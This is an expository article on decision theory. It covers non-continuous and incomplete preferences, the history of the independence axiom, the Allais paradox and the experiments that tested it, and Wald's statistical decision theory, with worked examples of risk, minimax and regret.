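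Textbooks such as *Game Theory* (2013) infer a player's attitude to risk from the shape of her utility function, but the reason for that attitude can't be inferred from the shape. Bernoulli explained a concave curve by the declining usefulness of additional money. A person who finds every dollar equally useful but hates uncertainty may have the same curve. Within the theory, the two people have the same preferences, and the difference between them matters only to someone who believes that there are facts about usefulness beyond the facts about choice.

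### Without continuity

Consider a man who ranks lotteries first by his chance of survival and looks at money only to break ties. Such preferences are lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. He satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but he has no utility function of the usual kind. He prefers staying as he is to any gamble that gives him ten dollars with probability 1 − p and death with probability p, however small p is. An expected utility representation would therefore need

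u(as he is) > (1 − p)·u(ten dollars) + p·u(death) for every p above 0.

As p shrinks towards 0, the right-hand side approaches u(ten dollars), so u(as he is) would have to be at least as high as u(ten dollars). This contradicts his preference for ten dollars over nothing.

Representing his preferences requires a richer kind of number. One option is to give each outcome a list of utilities and compare expected values entry by entry, moving to the next entry only to break a tie. In *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, outcomes fall into tiers. Ordinary utilities work within the lowest tier, and everything above it is incommensurably better. Its example is a commander who might risk nearly everything to win a war, and all his supplies to save his men. *When No Price Is Right* (2022) uses nonstandard numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. They can represent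 every lexicographic preference, and some preferences that violate continuity in other ways.

Dropping continuity causes problems in game theory, the theory's original field. *On the Foundations of Game Theory* shows that without continuity even finite two-person zero-sum games behave very differently from what the standard results suggest, although writers on games had long repeated that such utilities were perfectly satisfactory for game theory. In individual decisions, the loss from keeping continuity is small. If death is a million times as bad as ten dollars is good, a person will refuse the ten dollars whenever the risk of death exceeds about one in a million, but will still accept smaller risks, such as crossing the street.

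### Without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted completeness more than any of their other axioms. They allowed that a person might be unable to say either that she prefers one of two things or that they are equally desirable, and they thought that how often this happens is a question of fact. But they pointed out that the ordinalists' indifference curves also presuppose completeness. They argued that a person who can compare everything has a numerical utility, which makes the curves unnecessary, and that the curves do not exist for a person who can't. This is a strong reply to anyone who objects only to numerical utility, but an ordinalist who accepts completeness for goods has not yet accepted continuity and independence for gambles over them.

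Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the woman is indifferent between 40 dollars and a 0.6 chance of 100, she should prefer a 0.61 chance of 100 to the 40 dollars. If she can't compare them, she may still have no preference after that small improvement.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that without completeness one would get utilities with many dimensions, but they did not develop the idea. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann argued that completeness was too strong an assumption to describe economic behaviour. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) recounts that he studied preferences that satisfy only the remaining axioms. In 2004 Juan Dubra and his co-authors represented such preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. A person likes P at least as much as Q only if P has at least as high an expected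 utility on every function in the set. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) builds on this representation.

Suppose, for instance, that the woman is sure only that 40 dollars is worth somewhere between a 0.5 and a 0.7 chance of 100. She still prefers 40 dollars to a 0.45 chance of 100, because 40 dollars has the higher expected utility on all her utility functions. But the lottery that mostly gives 40 now has an expected utility anywhere from 0.45 to 0.59, so she cannot rank it against the even chance.

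She may still have to choose. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of decision theory, held that a rational person need only be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms. Here she could do that by settling on one value between 0.5 and 0.7 and keeping to it. In the cautious expected utility model, proposed in 2015, she values each lottery at the lowest sure sum that any of her utility functions would put on it. This completes her ranking, but it generally breaks independence because it favours sure things, whose value in money is the same on all the functions.

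Theories of this sort drop completeness and keep transitivity, while others, such as those built on regret, do the opposite. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that experimental subjects' choices show both departures together. It says that nobody has tested a model that allows for both, or even formulated one with mixtures and an independence axiom. The second claim may be too strong, since *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* credits Hara and co-authors with a representation of preferences over lotteries that satisfy independence but may be neither complete nor transitive.

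## The independence axiom and the Allais paradox since 1950

Independence has been the main target of objections to expected utility since 1950, but it was still missing from von Neumann and Morgenstern's list of axioms in the third edition of their book, in 1953. Readers in the late 1940s could see that anyone who maximises expected utility must satisfy independence, but not which of the listed axioms implied it. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) reconstructs how a small group of economists and mathematicians found the answer, partly in corridor conversations at the RAND Corporation.

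### The missing axiom

Herman Rubin wrote down the independence condition in a working paper in 1949. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash each published it in 1950, in the same issue of Econometrica. Neither cited a source or claimed the idea as his own, which suggests that their colleagues already took it for granted. Marschak pointed out the condition to the economist Paul Samuelson, whom later writers often credited with inventing it.

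Samuelson and the statistician Leonard Savage then changed each other's minds by letter. In 1948, Savage and Milton Friedman had claimed that expected utility needs only a weaker condition, under which a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them. Samuelson convinced Savage that this condition was not enough, and Savage convinced Samuelson that a reasonable person should obey the full axiom. Samuelson wrote that he accepted this after much brooding over the words "mutually-exclusive", which von Neumann and Morgenstern had already applied to the prizes in a mixture.

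The weaker condition is what the 1944 axioms on ordering and combining amount to when one applies them to single lotteries. To see how it falls short, suppose that a woman scores every lottery over tea, coffee and milk by the formula

(chance of tea + 0.6 × chance of coffee) ÷ (chance of tea + chance of coffee + 2 × chance of milk).

Coffee for certain scores 0.6. A lottery with a 0.75 chance of tea and a 0.25 chance of milk scores 0.75 ÷ 1.25, which is also 0.6, so she is indifferent. If a fair coin then decides whether she gets tea or keeps what she has, the coffee becomes an even chance of coffee or tea, which scores 0.8. The lottery becomes a 0.875 chance of tea and a 0.125 chance of milk, which scores about 0.78. She is no longer indifferent, so she violates independence. But her ranking is complete and transitive, a mixture always ranks between its parts, and her scores change smoothly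 with the probabilities. She would satisfy all the 1944 axioms if they were about single lotteries.

But the list treats equally good lotteries as a single object, and the French economist Edmond Malinvaud explained in 1952 exactly how this brings in independence. Write ⟨P⟩ for the class of all lotteries that a person likes exactly as much as P. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mix classes, so that α⟨P⟩ + (1 − α)⟨Q⟩ stands for the class of αP + (1 − α)Q. This makes sense only if the answer does not depend on which member we pick to represent each class, in other words only if

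P ~ P′ implies αP + (1 − α)Q ~ αP′ + (1 − α)Q.

This is the independence axiom, stated for indifference. For the woman with the odd scores, coffee and the tea-or-milk lottery belong to the same class, but an even mixture of that class with tea scores 0.8 or 0.78, depending on which member represents the class. The expression α⟨P⟩ + (1 − α)⟨Q⟩ is therefore not well defined for her, and using it assumes that no one has preferences like hers.

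Physicists make a similar assumption when they add masses. They assume that the mass of two joined objects stays the same if we swap one of them for another of equal mass. Fishburn and Wakker point out that experiments have confirmed this for masses, whereas experiments on choice have gone against the corresponding condition for preferences. Norman Dalkey had seen the hidden assumption in 1949, in a paper that few people noticed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned the "Samuelson-Malinvaud 'independence axiom'" in their 1953 preface and said that their discussion of natural operations covered what lay behind it. Marschak objected to their choice of objects on more practical grounds, because one can offer a person a lottery and watch what she does but cannot offer her an indifference class.

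### Herstein and Milnor's version

In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor gave a version that states independence explicitly and assumes only a weak form of it. They started from a mixture set, a collection in which any x and y can be combined, for any α from 0 to 1, into a mixture αx + (1 − α)y that is also in the set. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's algebra of combining, the order of the parts does not matter, and a mixture of mixtures reduces to a single mixture. A mixture with its full weight on x is x.

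A person's preferences over the set must then satisfy three axioms. First, they are complete and transitive. Second, they are continuous, meaning that for any x, y and z, the values of α at which the mixture αx + (1 − α)y is at least as good as z form a closed set, as do the values at which it is at most as good. Third, if x ~ x′, then ½x + ½z ~ ½x′ + ½z for every z.

The last axiom requires independence only for even mixtures, so that x ~ x′ implies ½x + ½z ~ ½x′ + ½z, but independence for other proportions follows. Mixing both sides evenly with z again gives ¼x + ¾z ~ ¼x′ + ¾z. For three quarters, an even mixture of x and ½x + ½z equals ¾x + ¼z. Replacing ½x + ½z with the equally good ½x′ + ½z, and then the remaining x with x′, gives ¾x + ¼z ~ ¾x′ + ¼z. Repeating such steps covers every fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and continuity extends the result to all other proportions.

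Herstein and Milnor proved that these preferences have a utility function that turns mixtures into weighted averages, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had wanted. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, calls such functions mixture-preserving and treats them as the abstract form of expected utility. The weights α need not be probabilities. In 1987 Menahem Yaari used a different mixture, which averages the payouts of two gambles at each percentile instead of averaging their probabilities. Applying independence to this mixture leads to a theory in which people value money at face value but distort probabilities. Whether independence is plausible therefore depends on the kind of mixture.

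### Reduction of compound lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated the reduction of compound (two-stage) lotteries as an axiom and left independence implicit in the objects their axioms described. Herstein and Milnor, like most later writers, made independence an axiom and built the reduction into their definition of a mixture.

The two assumptions do different work in the proof given earlier, which matches every lottery with a chance of the best outcome b and otherwise the worst outcome w:

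| Step in the proof | Reduction | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| A higher chance of b is better | rewrites a smaller chance of b as a mixture of a larger chance with w | makes replacing w by something better an improvement |
| Each prize gives way to its matching chance of b | not used | allows the swap inside the lottery |
| The result becomes a single chance of b | multiplies and adds the probabilities | not used |

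The woman with the odd scores accepts reduction, since she looks only at final probabilities, and the proof fails for her at the swap. Someone who enjoys suspense may accept every swap but does not regard the resulting compound lottery as equal to a single draw with the same odds, so the proof fails at the last step.

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, notes that decision theorists were late to separate independence from the reduction of compound lotteries. In 1990 the economist Uzi Segal argued for dropping reduction and keeping a form of independence. Most critics of expected utility have instead kept reduction and dropped independence, in part because their theories are easier to work with mathematically if compound lotteries reduce to simple ones.

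### Allais's two choices

In May 1952 the leading decision theorists met in Paris. Samuelson and Savage led the defence of expected utility, and its main opponents were three Frenchmen trained as economic engineers, Maurice Allais, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat. Allais pressed his objections throughout the conference without much success, and he turned to examples in the memoir he wrote that summer.

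The most famous one consists of two choices, first between A and B and then between C and D, with prizes in millions of French francs.

| | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Allais expected a very prudent person to choose A, because it makes her rich for certain, and then D, because both remaining options are long shots and D has the much bigger prize. If she maximises expected utility, her choices mean that

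A over B: u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0), so 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0);

D over C: 0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0), so 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100).

The two conclusions contradict each other whatever values u takes. A more sharply bending utility curve explained why Caius bought insurance, but it can't remove this contradiction. Choosing B and C would produce the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

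To trace the conflict to independence, let L be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Then

- A is 100 with probability 0.11, and 100 with probability 0.89;
- B is L with probability 0.11, and 100 with probability 0.89;
- C is 100 with probability 0.11, and nothing with probability 0.89;
- D is L with probability 0.11, and nothing with probability 0.89.

In each pair, one option mixes 100 with a third outcome, and the other mixes L with the same outcome in the same proportion. By independence, a person who prefers 100 to L must choose A and C, and one who prefers L to 100 must choose B and D. But rewriting B and D this way assumes reduction, so a person who chooses A and D may be violating reduction rather than independence.

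Allais also gave a second example, now called the common-ratio effect. A person takes 100 million for certain over a 98 per cent chance of 500 million, but prefers a 0.98 per cent chance of 500 million to a 1 per cent chance of 100 million. The chances of winning in the second pair are those in the first divided by a hundred, so expected utility requires the same choice in both.

Morlat had already presented an example of this type during the conference. One gamble carries a 1 per cent risk of the guillotine, a 49 per cent chance of 1,000 francs and a 50 per cent chance of 2,000. Another raises the risk of the guillotine to 2 per cent and the 2,000 francs to a million. Morlat said that many reasonable people prefer the safer gamble, but change their minds if the risks of death are 49 and 50 per cent, because the two risks then seem much alike. The probabilities and prizes change by the same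 amounts in both cases, so the switch is inconsistent with expected utility.

### Savage's slip and his correction

At the conference, Allais informally posed one or more such problems to Savage, whose answers violated his own theory. Savage discussed the case in his 1954 book, using prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000, and admitted that he had at first preferred A and D. He then imagined a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

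| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| B | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| C | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

If any ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Savage concluded that only tickets 1 to 11 should count, and on those tickets the two choices are the same. He still preferred A to B, so he changed his other answer from D to C. He was applying his sure-thing principle, which is the counterpart of the independence axiom for acts.

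The Norwegian economist Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had picked a convenient arrangement of the tickets. D gives a 10 per cent chance of the big prize, and that prize could just as well be on tickets 91 to 100. Then C and D differ on tickets 1 to 11 and on tickets 91 to 100, and removing the tickets on which they agree no longer turns the second choice into the first. Mongin thinks this undermines Savage's reply.

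The objection is less serious than that. Someone who cares only about the probabilities of the prizes must find D equally good however the tickets are arranged, so she may use Savage's arrangement to think about it. Fishburn and Wakker show that, given this assumption and the usual ordering and continuity conditions, the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent. Hagen's point is that Savage needed the assumption and did not state it. Allais accepted the assumption, since he thought that a rational person uses objective probabilities when she has them. But he denied that she may ignore the tickets that give the same prize under both options.

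### Plans and second thoughts

At the conference, Samuelson defended independence with a similar argument. Suppose a person prefers P to Q and must choose between a mixture of P with R and a mixture of Q with R, in the same proportions. If she draws R, her choice makes no difference. Otherwise she gets P or Q, and she prefers P. So she should prefer the mixture with P. Allais answered that Samuelson was replacing a judgement she makes before the draw with one she makes after part of the uncertainty is resolved.

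In one game based on the ticket draw, tickets 12 to 100 pay 100 million francs, and in another they pay nothing. In both, anyone who draws a ticket from 1 to 11 may choose between 100 million and the lottery L. Planning this choice in advance amounts to choosing between A and B in the first game and between C and D in the second. A person with Allais's preferences therefore plans to take the 100 million in the first game and L in the second. But once she has drawn, say, ticket 7, both games offer her the same choice. If she considers only what can still happen, she will choose the same option in both, and so break one of her plans.

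If she would take the 100 million, a trader can profit from her in the second game. She starts with C and pays a little to exchange it for D, which she prefers. If she draws a ticket from 1 to 11, she now holds L and pays a little more to exchange it for 100 million. She ends up with what C would have given her, but has paid twice. If she draws any other ticket, she gets nothing, as she would have with C, but has paid once. Savage first won Samuelson over with a book-making argument, which shows that a person would accept each of a series of trades that together leave her worse off.

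She could protect herself by looking ahead. Wakker (1988) lets a person who violates independence choose whether to decide before or after she learns the result of a chance event. In the second game, if she foresees that she will abandon L, she has a reason to decide before the draw, and even to pay not to see her ticket. An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to pay to avoid such free information, because she can always do what she would have done without it. This matters for the theory's claim to be Bayesian, since a Bayesian decision-maker welcomes evidence before she acts.

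Critics of independence have another reply, which the economist Mark Machina gave in 1989. He denied that a rational person must consider only what can still happen. On his view, the risks she ran on the way to ticket 7 still bear on what she should do there. She planned to take L because that gave her the best overall prospect at the start, and she now carries out that plan. She therefore never pays to reverse herself and has no reason to avoid seeing her ticket.

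This reply is consistent, but it makes her choice between 100 million and L depend on tickets that were not drawn. Offered that choice on its own, she would take the 100 million, but with ticket 7 in her hand, she takes L because 89 other tickets would have paid nothing. Defenders of independence find it hard to see why those tickets should matter to her now. Those who defend her choice answer that she chose a whole plan and that its parts have no separate value. The sequential argument is therefore only as strong as its premise that one should treat what remains as a new problem, and anyone who accepts that premise is already close to accepting independence.

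### How often people violate independence

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 but did not analyse the answers until the 1970s. Of about a hundred people whose replies he used, 46 per cent made choices in the paradox that violated expected utility. Controlled experiments began in the 1960s. Five studies published between 1968 and 1979, each with 19 to 72 subjects, found violation rates from 27 to 61 per cent, mostly below 42 per cent.

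The highest rate comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose 1979 paper made the paradox famous as a fact about behaviour. They asked people to choose between a hypothetical 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The sure sum was chosen by 82 per cent. In a second hypothetical choice, 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400, and 61 per cent chose the majority option both times.

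Counting violations is not enough, because people also make mistakes. Someone who answers both questions at random violates expected utility half the time, choosing A and D as often as B and C. Researchers therefore look for an imbalance between the two. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, applied this test to 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. A companion paper, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, gives the tally for both of Allais's examples:

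| | Experiments | Observations | Allais's pattern | No imbalance | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D paradox | 81 | 8,947 | 46.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Common-ratio effect | 143 | 14,909 | 59.4% | 30.1% | 10.5% |

Experimenters can make the Allais paradox appear, disappear or reverse. This fragility does little to defend expected utility, because the reverse pattern violates it too. People depart systematically from the theory, in one direction or the other, in two thirds of the experiments on the paradox and 70 per cent of those on the common-ratio effect.

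The size of the prizes and the wording of the question greatly affect the results. The table below gives some of the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues list in a manuscript version of their review. John Conlisk published his in 1989, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller in 2012, and Aurélien Baillon and co-authors in 2016.

| Experiment | People | Consistent with expected utility | A and D | B and C |
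|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions, one draw | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, imaginary millions, draw in steps | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, small imaginary sums | 501 | 78.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, small real sums | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
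| Huck and Müller, students, small real sums | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and co-authors, small real sums | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Among the Dutch public, moving from imaginary millions to small imaginary sums halved the frequency of Allais's pattern, while paying the small sums for real made little difference. Conlisk found that describing the draw in steps cut the pattern from 44 to 11 per cent. The description would have made no difference if people treated a compound lottery and its collapsed form as the same thing. Many people seem to obey independence when they can see the common part of the two options, but not when the probabilities have been merged.

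Baillon's experiment reversed the paradox by splitting the probabilities differently. In Allais's example, switching from A to B moves 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and only one to nothing. When experimenters divide the points about evenly between the top prize and nothing, choosing B and C often becomes the more common violation. Allais's pattern is more frequent when the middle prize is close to the top one, as it was in Kahneman and Tversky's question. Allais's design is also ambiguous, because A is both the only certain option and the only one that cannot leave a person with nothing. People may choose A because they like certainty or merely because they want to avoid getting nothing.

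Economists have often suspected that higher stakes would bring people closer to expected utility. The reviewed data support this for the common-ratio effect, where Allais's pattern is less frequent with high real stakes than with low ones. But for the A and D paradox, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that the pattern becomes about 4.6 percentage points more likely each time the real top prize grows by a factor of 2.7. Few of the real prizes in these experiments were large. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) ran the test with high real stakes and found more departures from expected utility than at lower stakes, so hypothetical payoffs do not fully explain the paradox.

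### A description or a standard

This evidence would not have surprised the participants at the Paris conference. Marschak said early in the conference that expected utility was too rigid to describe behaviour, and Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" as an explanation of what real people do. Their dispute with Allais was over whether it was a good standard of rational choice. A high rate of violations cannot by itself refute such a standard, just as common errors in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. Mongin argues that later decision theorists forgot that the dispute was about rationality when they turned the paradox into an empirical refutation.

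Allais's own definition of rationality had three parts. A rational person ranks her options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers a lottery that gives her a lower chance of reaching every level of prize. These demands do not imply independence, as a rule of the rank-dependent type, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in the early 1980s, illustrates. Let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 2. Instead of weighting utilities by probabilities, a woman squares her chance of getting at least 100 and her chance of getting 500, and adds the results, since each step up in prize is worth one unit of utility. Then

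- A scores 1² + 0² = 1, and B scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901;
- C scores 0.11² + 0² = 0.0121, and D scores 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02.

She chooses A and D. She is consistent, uses the stated probabilities, and always prefers better chances, but she gives extra weight to certainty. Calling her irrational requires a further argument, such as Samuelson's appeal to mutually exclusive prizes or the sequential argument.

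Allais gave two reasons for her choices. The first is security, since A guarantees a fortune and neither option in the second choice guarantees anything. The second is that the chances in a lottery affect one another's value. In A, the 11 chances in a hundred that distinguish it from B make the prize certain, whereas in C the same 11 chances of the same prize are the only chances of winning. Samuelson would reply that only one ticket comes up, so the chances cannot complement one another. But she chooses before the draw, among whole distributions of chances, and the fact that only one prize will materialise does not settle how she should value a distribution. Mongin concludes that these reasons make A and D defensible. They do not show that obeying independence can be irrational, which Allais sometimes wanted to claim.

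Savage treated his first answer as an error that he corrected on reflection. If most people did the same, that would support expected utility as a standard, and a few early experimenters tested whether they did. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives written arguments for both sides and then interviewed them. About 40 per cent had violated the theory at first, and in the interviews they moved towards it, though they may have been deferring to the interviewer. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices, and 17 of 29 subjects then chose A and D. Other subjects, who saw the arguments before choosing, rated Allais's reasons higher but mostly chose in line with expected utility. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to rate general rules, and the rule of preferring certainty scored higher on average than the rules behind expected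 utility. These samples are too small to show how many people would side with Savage, but some careful people clearly keep A and D after hearing his argument.

Defenders of independence can also say that such people do not violate it, because an outcome must include everything that matters to the decision-maker. Getting nothing after turning down a certain 100 million may be worse than getting nothing in a game where one expected to lose. Suppose that u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.15, and that getting nothing has a utility of 0 in C and D but −1 in B. Then the expected utility is 1 for A and 0.995 for B, and 0.11 for C and 0.115 for D, so someone who chooses A and D is maximising expected utility.

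This is Broome's defence of transitivity again, and it has the same drawback. The more freely we may redescribe outcomes, the less the axiom rules out. The theorem also requires preferences over every lottery built from the outcomes, including one that gives the bitter nothing for certain. That lottery cannot exist, because someone sure to get nothing would not have turned down 100 million to take it.

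## Wald's statistical decision theory, 1939 to 1950

Allais stated the probabilities of his prizes, but a statistician often cannot state the probabilities of her data, because they depend on something she does not know, such as the effect of a drug. She may also have no idea how probable each possible effect is. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, worked out how she could choose without those probabilities, in papers and a book published between 1939 and his death in 1950. Statisticians also call his theory decision theory. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, Wald weighted consequences by their probabilities, but he used only the probabilities of the data and assigned none to the possible effects.

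Statisticians of the 1930s mostly tested hypotheses or estimated quantities. MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, credits Wald as the first to treat both tasks formally as decisions, in a 1939 paper. He later called the subject "inductive behavior", a phrase the statistician Jerzy Neyman also used. A statistician's rule specifies what she will do for any data she might observe, and Wald wanted to know which rules are good.

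### A machine that may be faulty

The first example in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) is deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting a sample. A simpler problem is that of a machine's owner who suspects a fault and must decide whether to repair it. Her problem has five parts.

- The state of the machine is either faulty or sound.
- The acts are to repair the machine or to leave it alone.
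- The loss is a number for each act in each state. A repair costs 10 either way. Leaving the machine alone costs 100 if it is faulty and nothing if it is sound.
- The experiment is an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. A test flags 80 per cent of faulty machines and 10 per cent of sound ones.
- A decision rule assigns an act to every possible result of the experiment.

The risk function of a rule is its average loss over the possible data, worked out separately for each state:

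risk(state, rule) = the sum, over all results, of P(result | state) × loss(state, the act that the rule assigns to the result).

Suppose the owner follows the test, repairing the machine if the test flags it and leaving it alone otherwise. If the machine is faulty, her risk is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. If it is sound, her risk is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. This is one of four possible rules, since there are two test results and two acts.

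| Rule | Risk if faulty | Risk if sound | Average if the probability of a fault is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never repair | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Follow the test | 28 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 82 | 9 | 23.6 |

The 28 is an average over what the test might show on a faulty machine. It does not average over the two states, so each rule has two risks and no single number to rank it by. Even after the test has failed to flag the machine, the 28 still includes the 80 per cent of cases in which the test would have flagged a faulty machine. A Bayesian would instead hold the actual result fixed and average over the two states.

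Some rules can be compared without further assumptions. Following the test has a lower risk than doing the opposite in both states, so in Wald's terms it is uniformly better. A rule is admissible if no other rule is uniformly better. The first three rules in the table are all admissible, and each is best for some probabilities of a fault. If the owner knows that one machine in five is faulty, she can average each rule's risks, as in the last column, and follow the test because it has the lowest average. Wald called the rule with the lowest average risk the Bayes solution for that prior. Following the test is the Bayes solution for any prior probability of a fault between 1/73 and 1/3. The owner should always repair above that range and never repair below it.

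Wald also developed sequential tests, in which the experimenter decides after each observation whether to stop. He was responding to a complaint made in 1943 by a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, that statisticians wanted far too many rounds fired in tests of naval shells, when a seasoned expert could see much sooner which method was better. Suppose that the machine's owner may run her test twice, with independent results, and repairs the machine if either run flags it. If she stops at the first flag, she makes the same decisions as if she had always run the test twice, but she needs on average only 1.2 runs for a faulty machine and 1.9 for a sound one. Wald included the cost of observations in the risk.

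### Minimax and regret

Wald thought that a statistician seldom has a prior with which to average the risk. Spanos (2012), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, quotes the two reasons Wald gave in 1939. The first, which he took from Neyman, is that the unknown quantity is a constant and so has no probability in the frequentist sense. The second is that even when the quantity does vary, we usually have no way of finding out its distribution. For such cases Wald proposed the minimax rule, which has the smallest worst-case risk, and he defended it only as "a reasonable solution".

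Under minimax, the owner always repairs, because her worst-case risk is then 10, against 28 if she follows the test and 100 if she never repairs. Randomizing between rules does not help, because any chance of leaving a faulty machine alone raises the risk in that state above 10. She therefore ignores the test, and would do so even if it missed only one fault in a million. A perfect test would not lower her worst-case risk either, since she would still have to pay to repair a faulty machine.

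Leonard Savage attacked this feature in his 1951 review of Wald's book. According to Giocoli, Savage objected that in some problems no amount of experimentation would change what a minimax statistician does, and he wrote of this version of the rule that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested". He thought that Wald had confused the loss from an act with what is now called regret, the amount by which that loss exceeds the loss from the best act in the same state.

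The owner's best act is to repair the machine if it is faulty, which costs 10, and to leave it alone if it is sound, which costs nothing. Her regrets are therefore her risks minus 10 if the machine is faulty, and equal to her risks if it is sound.

| Rule | Regret if faulty | Regret if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 0 | 10 |
| Never repair | 90 | 0 |
| Follow the test | 18 | 1 |

Always repairing still has the smallest worst-case regret of the three rules, but now she can do better by mixing rules. If she follows the test with probability q and otherwise repairs, her regret is 18q if the machine is faulty and 10 − 9q if it is sound. These are equal, at about 6.7, when q = 10/27. She therefore repairs if the test flags the machine, and if it does not, she leaves the machine alone with probability 10/27.

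Savage's objection applies only when even the right act has a positive loss. In Wald's treatment of hypothesis testing, a correct decision has a loss of zero, so loss and regret are the same. Switching to regret also doesn't change how a Bayesian ranks the rules, because it lowers every rule's average loss by the same amount, ten times the probability of a fault.

Minimax regret has its own defect, because the regret of an act depends on which other acts are available. Suppose the owner may also send the machine back to its maker, which costs 4 if it is faulty and 60 if it is sound. The best act for a faulty machine now costs 4 instead of 10, so in that state always repairing has a regret of 6 and following the test has a regret of 24. The minimax regret rule still mixes these two and never sends the machine back, but the probability of following the test drops from 10/27 to 4/27.

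Critics called this kind of effect paradoxical. Savage replied that it makes sense for a group whose members hold different priors, because some of them may favour the new option and any compromise must take account of them. On his reading, minimax limits the "violence done to anyone's opinion". In the original example, every member expects a regret of 6.7, whatever probability she gives to a fault. Savage thought a single person never needs the rule, because she always has her own beliefs to act on. By 1972 he had given up minimax altogether, and in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) he listed it among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics.

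### The game against Nature

Wald noticed in 1945 that his problem had the form of one of von Neumann's games. Nature chooses the state, the statistician chooses a rule without knowing the state, and her loss is the risk. A mixed strategy for Nature assigns a probability to each state, so it is a prior. Nature's best strategy is the least favourable prior, which maximises the lowest average risk the statistician can achieve.

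When losses are measured as regret, the least favourable probability of a fault is 1/3. At that probability, always repairing has an average regret of 2/3 × 10, and following the test has an average regret of 1/3 × 18 + 2/3 × 1. Both are about 6.7, which is also the average regret the owner can guarantee by mixing the two rules. Neither player can do better, as in Ann's game of left and right.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had applied this way of thinking only to opponents who reason, not to uncertainties like Crusoe's weather. Wald admitted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. This is a weak argument for caution, since not knowing what Nature will do is no reason to expect the worst. But the mathematics of games also gave Wald a theorem that does not depend on such caution.

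### The complete class theorem

A class of rules is complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it is uniformly better. A statistician who considers only the rules in a complete class loses nothing. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) showed that, under weak conditions, for every rule there is a Bayes solution for some prior with no higher risk in any state. Wald's 1950 book extends the result to sequential experiments and proves full completeness.

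Suppose the owner ignores the test and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to repair. Her risks are 55 if the machine is faulty and 5 if it is sound. This rule is not a Bayes solution for any prior, and Wald's proof gives a better rule as follows.

1. Subtract 55 and 5 from the risks of every rule in the two states. The coin toss now scores 0 in both.
2. Find the minimax rule for these new scores. Its worst score cannot be above 0, because the coin toss achieves 0. It is therefore at least as good as the coin toss in each state.
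3. A minimax rule is a Bayes solution for the least favourable prior. It remains one when the 55 and 5 are added back, since this raises the average of every rule equally.
4. The coin toss is not a Bayes solution, so the two rules cannot have the same risks in both states. The minimax rule must be strictly better in at least one.

The better rule in this case is to follow the test with probability 50/73 and otherwise never repair. Its risks in the two states are about 50.7 and 0.7, each 4.3 lower than the coin toss's.

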